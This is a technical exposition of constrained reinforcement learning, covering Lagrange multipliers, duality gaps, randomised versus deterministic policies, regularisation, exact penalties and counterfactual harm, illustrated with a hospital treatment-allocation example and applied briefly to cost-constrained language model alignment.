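With a budget of 7, the search for the hospital's weight ended at λ* = 4, where two policies tie and neither solves the capped problem. Treating A alone harms 4 patients and treating A and B harms 10, while the best policy within the budget treats A and half of B. The weight is correct, but the objective J_Y − 4J_H gives this best policy the same score as the other two, so a solver may return one of them instead.

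### The capped optimum is one of many

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) states that, by strong duality, every solution of the capped problem maximises the penalised score at λ*, but a policy can maximise that score without solving the capped problem.

If λ* is positive, the only policies that solve the budgeted problem are those that maximise the penalised score and cause exactly δ of harm. At a weight of 4, the hospital gets the same score whatever share of B it treats, but only the policies that treat half of B on average solve the problem with a budget of 7.

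These ties arise because the penalised problem is an ordinary MDP with reward y − βh, and an ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy. In each state, the agent can take the action with the highest expected future total, choosing any one if several tie. So some deterministic policy maximises the score at λ*. If the capped problem can only be solved by mixing, that deterministic policy isn't a solution, and at least two policies must tie. A problem with finitely many states and actions has only finitely many deterministic policies, which produce only finitely many levels of harm, so almost every budget tight enough to matter falls between those levels.

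*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* calls it "seriously flawed" to think that finding λ* and then solving the ordinary problem is enough, and explains the flaw with rock-paper-scissors. If Bob picks each move with probability 1/3, Alice breaks even on average whatever she does, so always playing rock is as good as any other strategy. But always playing rock is still a bad strategy, because Bob can switch to paper. Bob has nothing to exploit only if Alice also picks each move with probability 1/3.

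In the hospital's problem, the multiplier corresponds to Bob. With a budget of 7, the expression J_Y − λ(J_H − 7) equals 64 − 3λ for treating A and B, 40 + 3λ for treating A alone, and 52 for treating A and half of B. All three equal 52 at λ = 4. The value of treating A and B falls to 49 at λ = 5, and the value of treating A alone falls to 49 at λ = 3, but the value of treating A and half of B is 52 at every weight. A solver that uses one fixed weight does not compare the policies at other weights.

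Fine-tuning the weight doesn't help either. At a weight of 3.99 the hospital treats A and B and harms 10 patients, and at 4.01 it treats only A and harms 4. *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint* (Beutler and Ross, 1985) describes the same kind of jump for long-run averages, where a tiny rise in the multiplier can move harm from above the budget to below it. A designer who sees that jump has found λ* but still has to work out how to combine the policies on either side.

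### Mixing at every step or once at the start

Beutler and Ross use a biased coin to mix two policies. One is the limit of the optimal policies as the weight approaches the critical value from below, and the other is the limit as it approaches from above. Both are optimal at the critical weight. If neither uses the budget exactly, one is over it and the other is under it. At every step, the controller tosses the coin to decide which policy to follow. Harm changes continuously with the coin's bias, so some bias uses the budget exactly.

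In the hospital, the right bias is one half because 7 is halfway between 4 and 10. This rule works because each patient needs only one decision. When actions affect later states, a controller that keeps switching between two policies visits states in proportions that are not an average of the two policies' proportions, so the designer has to search for the bias.

Switching at every step can even lower the score. Beutler and Ross warn that mixing two equally good policies this way can produce a worse one, unless both take a best action in every state, including states they never reach. In the two-injection treatment, a patient who has both injections gets 9 units of discounted benefit. Suppose the first injection causes 1 unit of harm and the weight is 9. Always injecting scores 9 − 9 = 0, and never injecting also scores 0. But tossing a fair coin before each injection brings 2.25 units of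 benefit and 0.5 units of harm on average, a score of 2.25 − 9 × 0.5 = −2.25, because half of the patients who have the first injection miss the second. The loss disappears if the policy that never starts the treatment would still give the second injection to a patient who had already had the first.

Drawing a whole policy at random before the first step avoids both problems, because expected benefit and harm are then averages over the policies in the draw, and the designer can calculate the probabilities directly. The draw only needs to include deterministic policies. *Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs* (2023) proves that for episodes with a fixed number of steps, every memoryless policy has the same occupancy measure as some random draw among deterministic ones. The proof makes all the policy's random choices in advance, one for each state at each step.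 Each set of choices defines a deterministic policy, and the probability of making those choices is that policy's probability in the draw.

Whether the hospital flips a separate coin for each patient in B or one coin for the whole group still affects risk. If harms to different patients are independent, the number of patients harmed has a standard deviation of 2.4 with separate coins and 3.8 with a single coin. The budget and the weight both apply only to the mean, which is 7 either way, so a hospital that prefers the smaller spread has to add that preference itself.

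### How much mixing is needed

Beutler and Ross report in a note added in proof that, with a single cap, some optimal policy randomises between two actions in at most one state and is deterministic everywhere else. In the hospital example, that state is group B.

*Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that with K caps on long-run averages, it is never necessary to randomise in more than K states. *Constrained Markov decision processes for response-adaptive procedures in clinical trials* (2024) uses Altman's theorems to derive a similar bound for trials that assign patients to treatments as results come in.

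With finitely many states and actions, the bound comes from counting constraints in the linear program for occupancy measures. If a linear program has an optimal solution, it has one with no more positive entries than constraints. This program has one balance equation for each state and one inequality for each cap. Every state the process visits needs at least one positive entry, for the action taken there, which leaves at most one extra action per cap across all states.

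A policy that randomises in only one state can still randomise many times if the process keeps returning there. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* points out that a memoryless policy may need to randomise infinitely often, and proves that an optimal policy exists that stops randomising after some step. That policy's actions, however, may depend on how much time has passed.

Similar bounds apply when a deterministic policy is drawn once at the start. *The Multi-Armed Bandit, with Constraints* (2012) cites a result of Feinberg and Rothblum that, for processes that eventually stop, a draw among W + 1 deterministic policies is enough for an optimal policy under W caps. Each of these policies differs from the next in exactly one state, as "A" and "A and B" do. Matching a policy that isn't optimal may take one more. *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proves that d + 1 deterministic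 policies can reproduce any policy's scores on d criteria, which makes three for benefit and harm. The geometry is that of a polygon, where a point on an edge is an average of two corners but a point inside may need three.

### A problem in which the weight rules out nothing

At λ*, the hospital still learns that it should treat A and leave out C. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues constructed a problem in which the right weight does not determine even part of the policy.

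An agent moves among three places, R0, R1 and R2. From R0 it must go to R1 or R2, and from either it can stay or return to R0. It must spend at least a third of its time at R1 and at least a third at R2, and as much of the rest as possible at R0. Spending at least a third of the time at R1 is the same as spending at most two thirds elsewhere, and likewise for R2, so this is a capped problem with two budgets of 2/3. One solution is to choose between the two available actions with equal probability in every place, so that the agent spends a third of its time in each.

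To replace the requirements with weights, a designer pays the agent 1 for each step at R0, λ₁ for each step at R1 and λ₂ for each step at R2. The result depends on how the two weights compare with 1:

| Weights | Best behaviour | Are the requirements met? |
|---|---|---|
| Both below 1 | Spend half the time at R0 | No, as only half the time is left and they need two thirds |
| λ₁ above 1 and above λ₂ | Stay at R1 forever | No |
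| λ₂ above 1 and above λ₁ | Stay at R2 forever | No |
| Both equal to 1 | Anything | Only by luck |

When both weights are 1, every step earns the same wherever the agent is, so all policies are optimal. They include the solution to the capped problem, but also the policy of staying at R1 forever. Finding the right policy among them is then exactly as hard as solving the capped problem.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues say the example is not contrived and expect such ties to be widespread. They are right about ties in general, because the argument from deterministic optima applies to almost any budget. But a tie among all policies is unusual. It occurs here because the shares of time in the three places always add up to 1, so the two constrained quantities determine the benefit. The same tie would occur in the hospital example if every group brought exactly 4 units of benefit per patient harmed.

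### Letting the multiplier steer

Their remedy is to make the multipliers part of the state. The agent learns a policy that takes its location and the current values of λ₁ and λ₂ as inputs. During training, the designer samples many combinations of locations and multipliers and gives the agent the weighted reward for each. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can learn this policy, because the problem is an ordinary one for given multipliers.

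The multipliers start to move when the agent is put to work. They begin at zero, and after every T₀ steps each one changes by the rule

new λᵢ = max(0, λᵢ + η(cᵢ − fᵢ))

where cᵢ is the required share of time at place i, fᵢ is the share the agent has just spent there, and η is a step size. If the agent neglects R1, λ₁ rises until going to R1 becomes the best behaviour. Apart from the floor at zero, the multiplier is a running total of how far the agent has fallen short, so it works as a memory. The best policy for a CMDP needs no memory if it can randomise, and here memory does the work of the coin.

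Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the agent meets all the requirements in the long run with probability one if some policy meets every requirement with a margin, rewards are bounded, and each block of steps gives an unbiased estimate of the policy's long-run averages. Under the same conditions, its average main reward falls short of the optimum by at most an amount proportional to η. In their simulation of the three places, the agent's policy at R1 flips from always leaving to always staying when λ₁ passes 1. The agent spends a third of its time at R1 on average over all blocks, though not exactly a third in any single block of ten steps. They also simulated an agent on a square field with four regions that it had to visit for at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 percent of the time. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements.

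If a hospital used this method on successive cohorts of sixty patients, it would treat everyone in group B in about half of the cohorts and nobody in group B in the rest. Harm would average 7 per cohort, but whether a patient in group B got the treatment would depend on how many earlier patients had been harmed. The guarantee also needs time to take effect, so it suits a system that keeps running but gives no assurance about a single short episode.

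A designer can save the policies that appear while the multiplier is adjusted and choose among them at random, instead of carrying the multipliers along. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) notes that the mixture of all these policies approaches an optimum even if the multiplier keeps oscillating and the latest policy never settles. For the hospital, this means storing two policies. Neural networks make this harder, because averaging the parameters of two networks doesn't average their behaviour. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues consider it impractical to store the whole sequence of networks, and consider finding a compact substitute a difficult problem in itself.

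### Making the maximiser unique

This problem arises only when policies tie for the highest penalised score at λ*. Every solution of the capped problem maximises that score, so if there is only one maximiser, it is the solution. In the hospital example, the maximiser is unique only when the budget is at a corner of the trade-off curve, such as 4 or 10. But a designer can make it unique at every weight by changing the objective slightly.

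The usual change is to charge the policy for departing from a reference policy. The size of the departure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which for a single decision is

KL = Σ_a π(a) ln( π(a) / π_ref(a) )

Here π(a) and π_ref(a) are the probabilities that the policy and the reference give to action a. The divergence is zero when the two agree and grows as they differ more. With a regularisation strength α, the new objective is J_Y − βJ_H − α KL. If the reference gives every action the same probability, the KL term amounts to a bonus for randomness, known as entropy regularisation.

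The charge removes ties because it is strictly convex. If two different policies tied for the highest score, a policy halfway between them would have a charge below the average of theirs and so score higher than both, which contradicts the tie being for the highest score. In problems with many steps, the halfway policy has to be the one whose occupancy measure is the average of the other two, since averaging action probabilities can lose benefit. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* therefore places the strict concavity in the occupancy measure, not the policy. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) proves that a regularised problem of this kind has exactly one saddle point, and uses this to make the policy itself converge during training.

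Suppose the hospital's reference is to treat each patient with probability 1/2, and it pays α times the KL divergence for each of the three groups. If treating a whole group has a penalised score of s, the best probability of treating its patients is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s/α))

With α = 2 and a weight of 4.05, the scores are 23.8 for A, −0.3 for B and −4.1 for C. The hospital treats practically everyone in A, 46 percent of B and 11 percent of C. Expected harm is 7.0 and benefit is about 51.6. The only solution already includes randomness, so no coin flip has to be added afterwards.

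| Strength α | Weight that gives a harm of 7 | Benefit there | Harm at a weight of 3.9 | Harm at a weight of 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4, if the tie is broken correctly | 52 | 10 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 4.00 | 52.0 | 9.7 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 4.05 | 51.6 | 7.7 | 6.8 |
| 10 | 4.42 | 48.1 | 7.6 | 7.4 |

A stronger KL charge makes harm less sensitive to the weight, so the weight is easier to set, but the policy brings less benefit. At a strength of 2, the hospital turns away patients in B while treating some in C, where treatment brings little benefit for the harm, only because the reference policy treats half of everyone. The weight and the budget now select the same policy, but both problems now include the KL charge. The selected policy maximises benefit minus that charge within the budget, while treating A and half of B still maximises benefit alone. With a very small charge the two policies are almost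 the same, but a tiny error in the weight again changes harm a lot.

### Language models

Developers of language models often change the objective in this way already. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a model to produce responses that score well on a reward model, a second network that predicts human preferences. They add a KL penalty, which keeps the trained model close to the original, to preserve the quality of the language and to stop the model from exploiting errors in the reward model. The unique maximiser is a by-product. It is also hard to argue that the penalty makes the objective worse here, since few developers would want the policy that maximises an imperfect reward model without it.

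To limit harm as well, developers add a second network that gives each response a cost, and cap the expected cost. For a given multiplier λ, the best policy multiplies the original model's probability for each response by exp((r − λc)/α), where r is the response's reward and c its cost, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, used this form to find λ* before any training. They state the cap as a minimum improvement in safety over the original model, but for a budget δ on expected cost the upper limit D(λ) becomes

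D(λ) = λδ + α E[ ln E_ref[ exp((r − λc)/α) ] ]

where the outer average is over prompts and the inner one over the original model's responses. The trained model appears nowhere in the formula. A developer can therefore sample responses from the original model, score them once and find the λ that makes D(λ) smallest. One round of ordinary training with the reward r − λ*c follows. Earlier methods alternated between updating the model and updating the multiplier, which is expensive with a large network.

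Huang and colleagues prove that the policy and multiplier are unique if some policy satisfies the constraint with a margin and the safety score differs between responses to the same prompt. With several constraints, different sets of multipliers could lead to the same policy if some weighted combination of the safety scores is the same for all responses to each prompt.

They tested the method on a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, using 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. For eight required margins of safety, from −1.4 to 5.4, they calculated the multiplier, predicted the improvement and trained a model. The measured improvements were close to the predictions, and the trained models nearly satisfied the constraints. They used safety scores from the same network for the calculation and for measuring the result. The experiment is therefore good evidence that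 the weight matches the budget, but not that the responses were safe by any other standard.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) also skip training in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*. They prove that as λ increases, expected cost falls at a rate equal to the average variance of the cost among responses to the same prompt, divided by α. Expected cost therefore never rises with λ, so a binary search can find λ*, the value at which expected cost equals the budget. The model then generates several responses to each prompt and returns the one with the highest r − λ*c. In experiments with three-billion-parameter versions of Llama and Qwen, weights below λ* exceeded the budget, while weights above it met the budget but reduced helpfulness more than necessary.

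Chittepu and colleagues treat the match between weight and budget as exact for this way of choosing among complete responses. That seems a little too strong, because picking the best of several samples isn't the same as sampling from the reweighted distribution, and the resulting cost also depends on how many samples the model draws. They call λ* a heuristic for methods that apply the score to each word or word fragment as the model writes, because an exact rule would have to average over every possible continuation.

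Part of their error bound comes from sampling a limited number of responses per prompt, and it grows exponentially with 1/α, where α is the KL coefficient. If reward, cost, the largest weight considered and α are all 1, bringing this part below 0.1 would take about 240 million responses per prompt. The bound is a worst case, and Huang and colleagues got good predictions from 128. But the error does grow as α shrinks, because the reweighted average then depends on a few responses that the original model rarely produces.

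The formulas for λ* also assume that the policy can give any response any probability. A real network can only produce the distributions its parameters allow. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) points out that the objective is no longer concave in those parameters. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, conclude that a multiplier calculated in advance does not give the best policy such a network can represent, and return to adjusting it during training.

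## Deterministic rules and neural network policies

So far, the match between budgets and weights has relied on policies that can randomise freely. Some designers don't want their policies to act at random. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random, and few hospitals would want to tell a patient that they were denied treatment at random. Designers may also be limited by a neural network that can only produce certain kinds of policy. Either restriction removes some of the attainable combinations of benefit and harm, so the trade-off curve may no longer be concave.

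### A budget of 7 without a coin

If the hospital has a budget of 7 and may not randomise, its best policy is to treat A and C, which causes 6 units of harm and 44 of benefit. As the plot of benefit against harm showed, no penalty weight makes this policy optimal, because it beats treating A alone only at weights below 2, and it beats treating A and B only at weights above 5.

The upper limits D(λ) are the same as before, because some deterministic policy always reaches the best penalised score. The lowest limit is still 52, at a weight of 4, so the duality gap is 52 − 44 = 8. At that weight, treating A and C has a penalised score of 20, which is 4 below the best and accounts for half of the gap. The other half comes from the one unit of budget that this policy leaves unused, which adds 4 to the limit.

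A larger budget can now increase the benefit even when the best policy doesn't use all of the current budget. Here, the best policy leaves one unit unused, but adding three units to the budget would raise the benefit by 20.

| Budget δ | Best deterministic policy | Benefit | Weights that select it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to just under 2 | Treat nobody | 0 | 10 or more |
| 2 to just under 4 | C | 4 | None |
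| 4 to just under 6 | A | 40 | 4 to 10 |
| 6 to just under 10 | A and C | 44 | None |
| 10 to just under 12 | A and B | 64 | 2 to 4 |
| 12 or more | A, B and C | 68 | 0 to 2 |

A penalty weight can match a harm budget even when there is a duality gap. At a budget of 5, the gap is 44 − 40 = 4, but a weight of 5 still gives the best deterministic policy, which is to treat A alone.

The table also shows that under a deterministic rule, a larger budget can take treatment away from a group. With a budget of 3, the hospital treats only group C, which gains least per unit of harm, because treating all of group A would exceed the budget. If the budget rises to 4, group C loses its treatment. A larger budget never has this effect when the hospital can randomise.

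### Points that no weight can reach

Suppose we plot the benefit of every allowed policy against its harm and stretch a rubber band around the points. The area inside the band is their convex hull. A penalty weight picks the last point that a straight line touches as it moves up the plot. That point is always on the edge of the hull, so a policy strictly inside the hull can't be the best at any weight. A budget can pick a policy inside the hull, because it picks the highest point on or to the left of a vertical line.

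Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give a smooth example in which penalty weights miss the best solution for almost every budget. They minimise cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε, with x between 0 and π/2. We can read x as a dose with benefit 1 − cos x and harm sin x, which both rise with x. For a budget of ε = 0.6, the best dose is arcsin 0.6, or about 0.64, and its benefit is 0.2.

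With a weight β, the score is 1 − cos x − β sin x. Its second derivative, cos x + β sin x, is positive except possibly at the end of the range, so the graph curves upwards and the highest score is at one end. A dose of zero scores 0 and the full dose scores 1 − β. The best choice is therefore the full dose, with a harm of 1, if β is below 1, and no dose if β is above 1. The two tie if β is exactly 1. For a budget between 0 and 1, every weight therefore gives either too much harm or none.

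Setting the penalty weight to the slope of the trade-off curve doesn't solve the capped problem. At a harm of 0.6 the slope is 0.75. With that weight, the full dose scores 0.25, no dose scores 0, and the dose that solves the capped problem scores −0.25, the lowest of any dose. On a concave curve, the slope at the budget is also the weight that minimizes the upper limit D(λ). Here the minimizing weight is 1 whatever the budget, and for a budget of 0.6 it leaves a gap of 0.4 between D(λ) and the best reward within the budget.

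Ramirez and colleagues point out that a designer can't easily check for this in advance, because finding the shape of the curve near the budget requires solving the capped problem. They use the example to argue for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, and report that a multiplier with damped updates finds the capped dose that fixed weights miss. But the example applies less to reinforcement learning, where an agent can often randomise. Giving the full dose with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise also has an expected harm of 0.6, and its expected benefit is 0.6, three times that of the capped dose.

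### When the patients supply the randomness

The hospital has only eight deterministic policies because it distinguishes only three groups of patients. If it can also tell the twenty patients in group B apart, a deterministic policy can treat the ten with the lowest file numbers. Treating those ten and group A gives a harm of 7 and a benefit of 52, the same as the best randomized policy.

Feinberg and Piunovskiy (2018) prove the general version of this in *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs*. They call an MDP atomless, or non-atomic, if no single state has a positive probability at the start or after any action. This can hold if the state is an exact body temperature, but not if it is a blood group. In an atomless discounted problem with bounded rewards, every policy has a deterministic counterpart with the same benefit and harm. The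 deterministic trade-off curve is therefore concave, and forbidding randomisation doesn't reduce the benefit achievable within any harm budget.

For a single decision, this follows from Lyapunov's convexity theorem. If several quantities are spread over a population so that no single member has a positive share of any of them, then for any fraction, some subgroup has exactly that fraction of each quantity. So instead of treating every patient with probability 1/2, a hospital can treat everyone in a subgroup that accounts for half of the total benefit and half of the total harm.

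Longer problems are harder, because changing the action in some states changes how often later states occur. Feinberg and Piunovskiy show that a continuous path of deterministic policies connects any two deterministic policies, so benefit and harm change continuously along it. With one quantity, deterministic policies can therefore attain every value between those of the two endpoints. They extend the result to several quantities by reducing the number one at a time. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2025), in *On the Feinberg-Piunovskiy Theorem and its extension to chattering policies*, prove it in two other ways and for more general state spaces. They also find that, among the occupancy measures with given values of benefit and harm, the corners are exactly the deterministic ones. In a finite problem, however, a corner may require choosing randomly between actions in one or more states.

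Rozada, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs*, use the theorem to prove that there is no duality gap among deterministic policies if the problem is atomless and some policy meets the constraint with a margin. They call the atomless assumption mild because random disturbances are common in physical systems with continuous states.

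This matters for medicine because many treatment rules use continuous measurements such as age, blood pressure or a risk score. Suppose the benefit of treatment in group B falls steadily with age, from 1.8 units for the youngest patient to 0.6 for the oldest, with ages spread evenly and the risk of harm the same for all. The average benefit is still 1.2, but the benefit per unit of harm now falls from 6 to 2 with age. At a weight of 4, the hospital treats A and the younger half of B, for an expected harm of 7 and a benefit of 55. This is the best policy for a budget of 7. Treating and not treating score equally only for patients exactly at the cut-off. A weight of 3.9 gives a harm of 7.15 and a weight of 4.1 gives 6.85, whereas the harm jumped from 10 to 4 when everyone in B had the same benefit.

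The age rule works so well because age affects the benefit. A measurement unrelated to benefit or harm, such as a file number, also removes the need for a coin flip, but everyone in group B still ties at a weight of 4. So the atomless condition makes the values match again, though the policies match only if the ratio of benefit to harm also varies smoothly. Rozada and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add a small penalty on large actions to make the right policy easier to find.

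Real treatment rules may also fail to meet the condition. Records often give age in whole years. A guideline may have to be simple enough to remember, while the theorem allows any rule. A list of sixty known patients isn't atomless either, but the best policy for one budget needs to randomize treatment for at most one of them. Leaving that patient untreated gives a deterministic policy that loses at most one patient's benefit.

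### Finding the best deterministic policy

A finite capped problem is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly, if the policy is allowed to randomise. Requiring a deterministic policy makes the problem NP-hard, which McMahan says was shown nearly 25 years before his own paper. A fast method for every case would therefore also give fast solutions to a huge class of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. The hospital's choice is an instance of the knapsack problem, in which a hiker packs the most valuable items that a bag can carry. With three groups there are eight combinations to check, but with forty there are about a trillion.

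*Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that when there is a cap on the running total of cost at every moment, the problem is NP-complete even with one state and two actions. In this case, the agent takes or leaves one item at each step, and costs are never negative, so a cap on the running total is the same as a cap on the final total. With two or more such caps, just finding a policy that satisfies them is NP-hard in general.

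With a single cap, however, good approximations are possible. For problems with finitely many states and steps, McMahan gives an algorithm that comes as close to the best benefit as desired, in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem and the accuracy required. It looks for the least harm that achieves a given benefit, rather than the most benefit that a given budget allows. For the hospital, a benefit of at least 44 requires 6 units of harm, and any greater benefit requires at least 10, so the most benefit possible within a budget of 7 is 44. In longer problems, the agent keeps track of the benefit it still has to deliver and divides this requirement among the possible next states. The algorithm rounds the benefit levels to limit their number, but it doesn't round the harm, so the resulting policy stays within the budget.

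Problems with continuous states and actions need other methods. Rozada and colleagues train a deterministic policy directly, assuming that the value of an action, including their extra charge, is concave in the action. In *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025) object that the number of samples this requires grows like ε⁻¹⁸, where ε is the permitted error. Halving the error would then take about 262,000 times as many samples. They also warn that an agent that never varies its own actions may not explore enough if the environment has little randomness. They instead train a policy with random noise in its actions or parameters, then switch the noise off. They prove that this approaches the best deterministic policy, assuming that training can't get stuck far from an optimum.

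### What a neural network can represent

Paternain and colleagues use a number ε to measure how far a network falls short of representing every policy. For any policy, some setting of the network must come so close that, in every state, the differences between the two sets of action probabilities add up to at most ε. Let B_Y and B_H be the largest possible sizes of y and h in one step, and let D_θ be the lowest upper limit when only the network's policies are allowed. For discounted sums, their argument gives

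v(δ) − (B_Y + λ_ε B_H) ε/(1 − γ)² ≤ D_θ ≤ v(δ)

where v(δ) is the best benefit without the restriction and λ_ε is the multiplier for a budget that is lower by B_H ε/(1 − γ)².

Paternain and colleagues print the factor as ε/(1 − γ), but their proof uses occupancy measures that add up to 1, so it leaves out one division by 1 − γ. A small example confirms the error. A machine earns 1 unit at every step until the policy presses the wrong button, which stops the machine for good. With γ = 0.9, a policy that never errs earns 10. If the network can't give either button a probability below 0.005, then ε is 0.01 and the network can earn at most about 9.57. This is below the printed bound's minimum of 9.9 but above the corrected minimum of 9.

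The multiplier appears in the bound because an approximate policy may cause slightly more harm than the one it copies. To stay within the budget, the network has to copy a policy that meets a lower budget, and lowering the budget by one unit reduces the benefit by at most λ_ε. The same reasoning limits how far the best network within the budget falls short of v(δ), so the duality gap among network policies is no larger than the bound. If y, h and λ_ε are at most 1, γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.001, the loss is at most 0.2 units out of a possible 10. The bound gives no guarantee if no policy meets the lowered budget, which is always the case when the budget is zero and harm can't be negative.

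The condition on ε is demanding, as Paternain and colleagues admit. A typical network for continuous actions outputs only the mean of a distribution, and sometimes its variance. Such a network can't give a full dose with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise, only a dose in between, perhaps with some spread. For this network ε is close to its maximum of 2, the bound is uninformative, and the trade-off curve can have the shape of the cosine example. A network that outputs a separate probability for each of a few actions avoids this problem.

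The bound compares exact optima, so it doesn't depend on how well training works. But an algorithm that relies on it has to solve a penalised problem for every multiplier it tries. Paternain and colleagues assume that training always gets within a fixed distance of the network's best possible score. They cite the good performance of reinforcement learning algorithms as support, which is encouraging but doesn't show that training avoids poor local optima.

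An experiment tested both conditions on a grid where an agent had to reach a goal by one of two bridges and avoid the unsafe bridge with 99 percent probability. Solving each penalised problem exactly with a shortest-path method effectively eliminated the duality gap. With a single training step for each multiplier, the gap shrank more slowly. Forcing the agent to treat neighbouring squares alike widened the gap, and with very large blocks of squares the agent couldn't learn a successful policy.

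### Charging only for harm above the budget

A designer can reach the points that an ordinary weight misses by charging only for harm above the budget:

maximise J_Y(π) − c · max(0, J_H(π) − δ)

Suppose the hospital can randomise and has a budget of 7. Going over the budget gains at most 4 units of benefit per unit of harm, so it isn't worthwhile at any charge c above 4. Staying under the budget loses at least 4 units of benefit per unit of harm avoided and saves no charge. The only solution is therefore to treat A and half of B. A charge of 5 or 100 gives the same policy, while an ordinary weight of 100 would lead the hospital to treat nobody. In optimisation theory, such a penalty is called exact because a finite charge gives the true solution. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that if benefit is concave, harm is convex and some option meets the budget with a margin,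 the penalised and capped problems have the same solutions whenever c is greater than λ*. A CMDP satisfies the first two conditions when we write it in terms of occupancy measures.

If the hospital can't randomise, c has to be larger. Treating A and C stays within the budget and scores 44, while treating A and B exceeds it by 3 and scores 64 − 3c. Treating A and C is better only if c is above 20/3, or about 6.7. The smaller the amount by which the next policy exceeds the budget, the larger c has to be. At a budget of 9.9, treating A and B exceeds it by only 0.1, so c has to be above 200. In the cosine example with a budget of 0.6, any c above 2 selects the dose that no ordinary weight could select.

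With an ordinary penalty weight, the agent receives y − βh at each step. A penalty on harm above the budget can't be split across steps this way, because whether one more harmed patient adds to it depends on the expected harm of the whole policy, including harm to patients the agent hasn't seen yet. Penalizing the excess in each episode doesn't work either, because a policy that meets the budget on average will exceed it in some episodes and be penalized for them.

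No reward that depends only on the state and the action can replace the charge. With any such reward, some deterministic policy is optimal, but when c is 5 the hospital's only optimal policy randomises. Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) point out more generally in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* that fixed rewards can't express goals that are convex functions of the long-run distribution of states and actions, including constrained problems.

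Training is still possible if the reward changes with the policy. In *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026) estimate the current policy's occupancy measure from a batch of runs and use it to calculate a "pseudo-reward" for the next update. For the hospital with a c of 5, the pseudo-reward is y − 5h when expected harm is above 7, and y when it is below. Training on y − 5h alone would lead to treating only A, while training on y alone would lead to treating everyone. The solution is where the reward switches, so the updates have to be small.

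Wolf and colleagues mainly use the square of the excess, which avoids the sudden switch. But the squared penalty is close to zero for small excesses, so the solution always exceeds the budget a little. The hospital would go over by 2/c units, or 2 units when c = 1 and 0.2 when c = 10. As *CSPO* (2026) notes, smooth penalties like this typically match the capped problem exactly only as the coefficient goes to infinity, and large coefficients can make training noisier and the agent too cautious.

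An exact penalty needs only a finite c, but the designer has to choose it without knowing λ*. In *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022) add an exact penalty to each update of a standard training algorithm. They state that a c equal to the largest multiplier is enough to give the same solutions. This isn't quite right, because at a c of exactly 4, treating A and B scores 64 − 12 = 52 and ties with the capped solution. They also prove that the worst-case error from reusing data gathered under the previous policy grows in proportion to c, so their algorithm raises c gradually up to a maximum. They found that one fixed value of c worked well across different tasks when the estimates of benefit and harm were put on a common scale.

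## Counterfactual harm in learned treatment policies

The hospital example took the number of patients harmed by each treatment as given. To measure it, a hospital first has to decide what to compare a patient's outcome with. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills the other 20 percent. Both treatments have a survival rate of 80 percent. Compared with no treatment, treatment 1 harms no one, because every patient who dies after it would have died anyway. Treatment 2 harms 10 percent of patients, because half of those it kills would have recovered on their own.

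A cost signal that counts deaths is 0.2 for both treatments, so neither a cap nor a weight on deaths can distinguish them. Counterfactual harm can, because it compares each patient's outcome with what would have happened to the same patient under a reference action, here no treatment.

### Harm rate, harm value and ordinary costs

Let Y(a) be the outcome a patient would have under action a, and let a′ be the reference action. The harm rate in state x is the probability of doing worse than under the reference:

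HR(x; a, a′) = P( Y(a) < Y(a′) | x )

The harm value also measures how much worse:

HQ(x; a, a′) = E[ max(0, Y(a′) − Y(a)) | x ]

If a drug lowers the outcome of one patient in ten by 1 unit, its harm rate and harm value are both 0.1. If it lowers the outcome of one patient in a hundred by 10 units, its harm value is still 0.1 but its harm rate is 0.01. The two measures are equal when the outcome is either 0 or 1, as with survival.

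An ordinary cost signal records something that happened, such as a side effect. *Safe Individualized Treatment Rules with Controllable Harm Rates* (Wu, Jiang and Luo, 2025) mentions Xigris, a sepsis drug that reduced deaths in a trial but was associated with a higher rate of serious bleeding. A trial can measure the extra bleeding by comparing the average rates in the treated and untreated groups. Comparing average death rates can't show what share of patients died because of the drug, since the drug may have saved others.

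The harm from withholding treatment depends on the reference. It is zero when the reference is no treatment, but when the reference is treatment 1, withholding treatment harms the 30 percent of patients who die untreated and would have survived with treatment 1.

Counterfactual harm is measured against a reference action, so it excludes damage done by the illness itself. A policy that always takes the reference action causes no counterfactual harm and therefore meets any harm budget. If the budget is positive, the policy's harm is strictly below it, so Slater's condition holds.

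### Aversion to harm and aversion to variance

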